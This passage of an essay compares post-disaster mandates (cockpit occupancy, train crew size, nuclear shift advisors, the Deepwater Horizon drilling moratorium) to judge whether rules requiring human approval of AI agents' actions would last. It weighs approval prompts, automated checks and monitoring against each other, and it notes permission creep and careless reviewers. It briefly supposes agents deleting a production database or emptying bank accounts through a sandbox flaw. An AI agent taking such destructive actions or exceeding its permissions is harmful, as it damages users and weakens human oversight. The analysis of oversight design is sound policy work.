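In July 2016, EASA (2016) replaced the recommendation with one that airlines assess the risk and decide for themselves. German airlines dropped the second person the following April. Their association said an evaluation had shown that the rule created other risks without increasing security, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four other pilot suicides like the Germanwings crash, and the pilot was alone in only two of those, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017). The airlines also promised psychological counselling and more support for staff.

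The European recommendation lasted 16 months, and the German airlines' practice lasted about two years. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, so this is not a clear example of a rule fading with the memory of a disaster.

EASA is now mainly worried about a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone behind a locked, reinforced door, and it cites a 2024 Lufthansa incident among others. Counselling does little about that danger. EASA also had ten more years of evidence from the United States, China and Japan, which require two people in the cockpit, and from some European airlines that had kept the practice voluntarily. That evidence suggested that any new risks did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out.

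The recommendation is still not binding. An airline can leave one pilot alone in the cockpit if it documents its risk assessment and convinces the national authority that its alternative is equally safe.

### A second person on the train

In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, describes the US regulatory response. Within a month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee to study crew size, but its working group couldn't agree on recommendations. The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in March 2016 and withdrew it in May 2019, saying that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe.

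Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not dealt with the safety concerns that most commenters raised. The agency proposed a new rule in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024. It took effect that June, almost eleven years after Lac-Mégantic.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires two crew members by default but allows exceptions. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that they had run for two years. The largest railroads must apply for permission to use one person, and the agency will grant it if one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. Many one-person trains also need an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes if the engineer stops responding.

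The FRA puts the cost of its crew size rule at about $6.6 million over ten years, two thirds of it for alerters. Its cost table has no line for the second crew member's wages. The omission makes more sense given that labour agreements already kept two-person crews on all the largest railroads, as Vantuono points out in *FRA Crew Size Rule*. The rule therefore added little to wages in 2024, but it could add a lot by 2034 if railroads would otherwise have cut their crews by then.

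The railroads argued in court that these lost savings were the rule's largest cost. If the rule stops the industry from cutting even ten conductor jobs, at an illustrative $100,000 each, the lost savings exceed the FRA's official cost estimate, which works out at $0.94 million a year. The court rejected the argument because railroads can still apply to run trains with one-person crews and hadn't shown that the FRA would refuse. Vantuono, who edits the trade magazine *Railway Age*, thinks approval will be extremely difficult to get.

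The FRA said it didn't have enough data to put a value on the rule's benefits. It cited a rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022, but the increase doesn't show how many accidents a second person would have prevented. The dissenting judge made a similar objection. The majority held that the agency could rely on safety research and first-hand accounts without waiting for more crashes. So a rule that keeps a person in place can survive a legal challenge even if nobody has measured how much harm it prevents.

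Unions did much to keep the issue from being dropped. SMART-TD, which says it is North America's largest railroad union, brought the case that overturned the 2019 withdrawal and joined the later case to defend the rule. Sixteen states also supported the rule, and more than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments were in favor. The first Trump administration withdrew the original proposal, but the second defended the 2024 rule in court, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. Lassen (2024) reports in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* that the Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary".

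The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026 by two votes to one. The following month, industry groups asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). BLET wants permanent protection for the two-person crew, since a later administration could try to repeal a regulation.

### An engineer in the control room

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to have, from January 1980, a shift technical advisor, who advised the shift supervisor but didn't operate the controls. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident.

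Utilities paid for the advisor and could often pass the cost on to customers through regulated electricity prices. At an illustrative $100 an hour, staffing the post for every hour of the year costs about $876,000. A large reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the advisor costs less than 0.3% of revenue. The advisor also doesn't delay normal work, unlike a person who must approve an agent's every action.

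In its 1980 clarification of its Three Mile Island requirements, the NRC said that better-trained supervisors and better control rooms could eventually make the post unnecessary. In a 1985 policy statement, the commission let plants combine the job with that of a senior operator, and said it preferred this arrangement. The person with the engineering knowledge would then also have the authority to act on it. The requirement for engineering expertise on each shift has lasted more than 45 years, but a plant can meet it without an additional person.

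### The drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. In late May, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June, and the department issued a new one in July, due to expire on November 30. It lifted this one early, on October 12, saying new safety rules and better preparation for spills had reduced the danger.

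A federal report that September estimated that the moratorium would reduce drilling companies' spending by about $1.8 billion over six months and temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The drop in spending comes to about $300,000 per well per day. Drilling companies, their suppliers and their workers bore the loss, although BP, which owned the well that blew out, set up a $100 million fund for unemployed rig workers. Environmental groups supported the moratorium, while local politicians and businesses that serviced the rigs fought it. One of those businesses, Hornbeck Offshore, brought the lawsuit that stopped the moratorium in June.

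After the moratorium ended, companies had to satisfy new rules before they could resume drilling. At the end of February 2011, the government approved the first new deepwater well of the kind it had suspended. The main drilling safety rule required engineers to certify parts of each well's design and independent experts to verify that emergency equipment could seal the well. The Interior Department estimated the rule's cost at $183 million a year. The moratorium had reduced spending at an annual rate of $3.6 billion, about 20 times the rule's estimated cost.

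The rules have changed since then but still exist. The department added stricter requirements for well control in 2016, at an estimated cost of $890 million over ten years. It relaxed some of them in 2019 under the first Trump administration and restored several in 2023 under President Biden. The moratorium lasted less than five months, so looking at it alone would understate how long the response to the spill lasted.

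### Five questions about durability

The four cases suggest five questions to ask about a proposed mandate.

| Case | Is the cost visible and rising? | Does an organised group defend it? | Is there a standing regulator? | Can outsiders observe compliance? | Is a cheaper substitute accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Crews notice it on every flight, but it is small | Pilots' unions opposed it | Yes, but it only gave advice | Yes | Yes in 2016, less so in 2026 |
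| Train crew | Mostly hidden, and could rise with automation | Yes, unions and some states | Yes | Yes | Only with approval or under an exception |
| Control room | Small and steady | Mainly the regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, the combined job |
| Drilling moratorium | Large and growing every day | Environmental groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, new safety rules |

Cost best distinguishes the measures that lasted from those that didn't. The moratorium was by far the most expensive per day and ended soonest, while the control-room advisor was a small fixed expense and lasted longest. But EASA relaxed the cockpit recommendation after 16 months even though it was also cheap, so a low cost doesn't guarantee that a measure will last.

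The role of organised groups is harder to interpret. The train rule would probably not exist without the unions, but the NRC kept its requirement without a comparable campaign. The pilots' unions also show that a group won't defend every rule that adds a person. They objected to having a flight attendant stand in the cockpit for five minutes, yet Niles reports in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, campaigns against flying with only one pilot. Of the two roles, only the second pilot's is a job for the association's members.

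All four cases had a regulator and a checkable requirement, so we can't use them to judge how much either matters. But they do show that a regulator can work for or against a requirement. EASA had the staff to notice that its advice was unpopular and, ten years later, that airlines still had a problem.

When a cheaper substitute appears, a rule usually changes before it ends. The control-room job became part of another job, and safety standards replaced the drilling ban. A recent US proposal on railway crossings more closely resembles the choice between approval prompts and an automated check. Since the 1930s, US rules have in some form required school buses and lorries carrying hazardous materials to stop at railway crossings whether or not a train is coming. According to NPR's *School buses, hazmats, would no longer have to stop at many railroad* (2026), the Department of Transportation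 now proposes that at more than 70,000 crossings with automatic warnings, these drivers must stop only when the warning is on.

The department argues that the change would save time and might prevent rear-end crashes. There were no collisions between trains and school buses from 2016 to 2024, which some opponents take as proof that stopping works. The record could also mean that the automatic warnings work, or that such accidents are rare. A safety rule that succeeds can look unnecessary. The proposal may still fail, and the required stop has already lasted about 90 years even though it delays drivers at every crossing.

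The cases also give mixed evidence on whether hasty rules are fragile. EASA and the Interior Department acted within weeks, and both soon changed course. The NRC took less than ten months to put advisors on duty, and that requirement survived. The FRA took almost eleven years, which gave it time to collect evidence but left a long period with no rule.

Four hand-picked cases can't give a survival rate. Even if three of four randomly sampled rules had survived, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19% to 99%. These four aren't a random sample, because people remember famous disasters and controversial rules. "Survival" is also hard to define, since the cockpit recommendation would have counted as a failure in 2017 but a success in 2026.

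### What broader studies add

Political scientists and legal scholars have studied larger sets of disasters, though not approval mandates. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He finds that a disaster does more to change policy when an organised community already has proposals. Scientists and engineers formed such a community around earthquakes, but hurricanes mostly lacked one.

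Two law professors seem to disagree about whether strict regulation lasts after a financial crisis. John Coffee, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight becomes strict after a crash and loosens as the public loses interest and the industry keeps lobbying. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark* (2014), argues that laws passed in a crisis are often badly designed and very hard to repeal. She recommends making them expire unless lawmakers renew them.

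An approval mandate can remain law long after it stops having much effect. Repealing a statute takes a majority and a public vote, but regulators can weaken it by granting exemptions, and companies by complying carelessly. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds no single pattern in how governments respond. It is therefore unwise to use the size of an accident alone to predict whether a rule for AI agents would last.

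### Applying the questions to agents

The table compares three kinds of rule, with costs based on the earlier break-even example, in which 100 of 10,000 requests are irreversible. The second cost is for an agent four times as fast, so each minute of waiting costs $2 instead of $0.50.

| | Approve every action | Approve irreversible actions | Narrow permissions with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval cost, original agent | $15,000 | $700 | None for routine actions |
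| Human approval cost, faster agent | $50,000 | $1,600 | None for routine actions |
| Likely defenders | Few | Professions, unions, some insurers | Security teams and auditors |
| Existing regulator | Rarely | Sometimes, as in finance and medicine | Sometimes |
| What an outsider can check | Whether someone clicked | Whether someone clicked, and how long they took | Settings, logs and test results |
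| Cheaper substitute | Automated checks | Making the action reversible | It is the substitute |

A rule requiring approval of every action does badly on nearly every question. Users notice the delay at each prompt, and the delay holds up more work as agents get faster. No occupation depends on approval prompts for its jobs the way conductors depend on two-person train crews, and most users have already used settings that avoid some or all of the prompts. Automated checks are also much cheaper than human approval and did far better than people in Anthropic's own test. If a legislature passed such a rule for coding agents, companies would have strong reasons to ask for exemptions.

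A rule requiring approval of irreversible actions is more likely to last. Its cost starts low, though it more than doubles with the faster agent. The break-even loss for careful approval rises from about $1,200 to $2,700, which is still far less than the damage from losing a production database. In finance or medicine, the rule could also fit into work that regulators already inspect, and professionals there might defend it partly because it protects their jobs.

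The weak point of an approval mandate would be its definition of "irreversible." A company could avoid the mandate by adding backups so that deletions can be undone, which would be a real improvement, or by simply relabeling deletions as reversible. The FRA's rule deals with a similar problem by making the largest railroads show that one crew member is as safe as two before they remove the second. An approval mandate could put the same burden on a company that wants to let an agent make payments without approval. Railroads normally wait up to 120 days for a decision, but a company may update its agent every few weeks, so the exemption would have to cover a type of action and a required level of performance rather than one version of a model.

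Narrow permissions with monitoring would probably last longest, mainly because agents don't have to wait for a person each time. Their costs are easy to overlook and include tasks that fail without the right access and the roughly 20% of extra computing that OpenAI's monitoring uses. The permissions would most likely fail gradually, as a team asks for one more website, then one more database, until after two years the agent can reach almost everything. An auditor could catch this by comparing the agent's current access with its access a year earlier, which is easier than finding out whether a reviewer was paying attention.

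### Whether a severe incident would change this

One position is that a bad enough accident would make approval mandates both politically possible and durable. The best evidence is the train rule. Lac-Mégantic made one-person crews a policy issue, and they remained one through a failed proposal, two court cases and three changes of party in the White House. The control-room advisor role has also lasted. On this view, the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 led to few approval rules because they caused too little harm to the public. An agent that shut down a hospital's systems or emptied thousands of bank accounts would lead to more of them.

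The kind of accident would matter as much as its size. The Germanwings pilot was alone in the cockpit, and the train at Lac-Mégantic had a crew of one, who had parked it and left for the night before it rolled away. In both cases, requiring a second person was an easy remedy to propose. If an agent emptied bank accounts through a flaw in its sandbox, the obvious remedy would be to fix the sandbox. People would probably demand human checks if the agent had instead used ordinary payments that nobody reviewed.

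For an accident to produce a lasting rule, someone must also keep pressing for the rule after the news coverage stops. Unions did this for trains. For agents, the closest equivalents are workers who want a human decision before a dismissal, and professionals who want to keep signing off on work in their own field. Both groups would defend rules about those particular decisions, but they have little reason to care whether a programmer approves shell commands.

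The opposing position is that approval mandates lapse or become a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He says the policies also make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and let officials and vendors shift the blame to the person who was supposed to be watching.

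The low catch rates for dangerous commands fit Green's first claim. His second claim helps explain how a mandate could survive without working. Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and a careless one takes 20 seconds. Careless reviews prevent little harm, but a company that allows them saves 92% of its reviewers' time and still has a record of every approval. It then has much less reason to lobby for repeal, and politicians can keep saying that a human is in control.

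One reply to Green is that people's performance depends on what they have to review and how. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a better display more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved. A mandate limited to a few important actions, with a well-designed screen, could do much better than the policies Green criticises. The study doesn't settle the matter, because real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests than its participants did.

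Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can have roles besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility, treating someone with dignity or deliberately slowing a process down. A worker facing dismissal may reasonably want a human to decide even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. This is a good defence of approval for decisions about people, but a weak one for a programmer approving edits to a file, where nobody's dignity is at stake and the delay is most of the cost.

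Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and he would let the public review the case before the agency goes ahead. A similar rule for agents would require a company to show regularly that its reviewers catch most of the dangerous requests that a tester plants among real ones. This would cost more than recording approvals, so companies would resist it more. But it would give regulators a standard to enforce and reveal when a reviewer had stopped reading the requests.

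For routine actions, the second position is more convincing because the cost is too visible, the substitutes are too good and no particular group would defend the rule. For a small class of irreversible or personal decisions, a severe incident could plausibly produce an approval mandate that lasts for decades, if a regulator and an organised group supported it. Even if the mandate lasted, people might stop reading the requests, and the most direct way to check is to test them regularly with planted requests.
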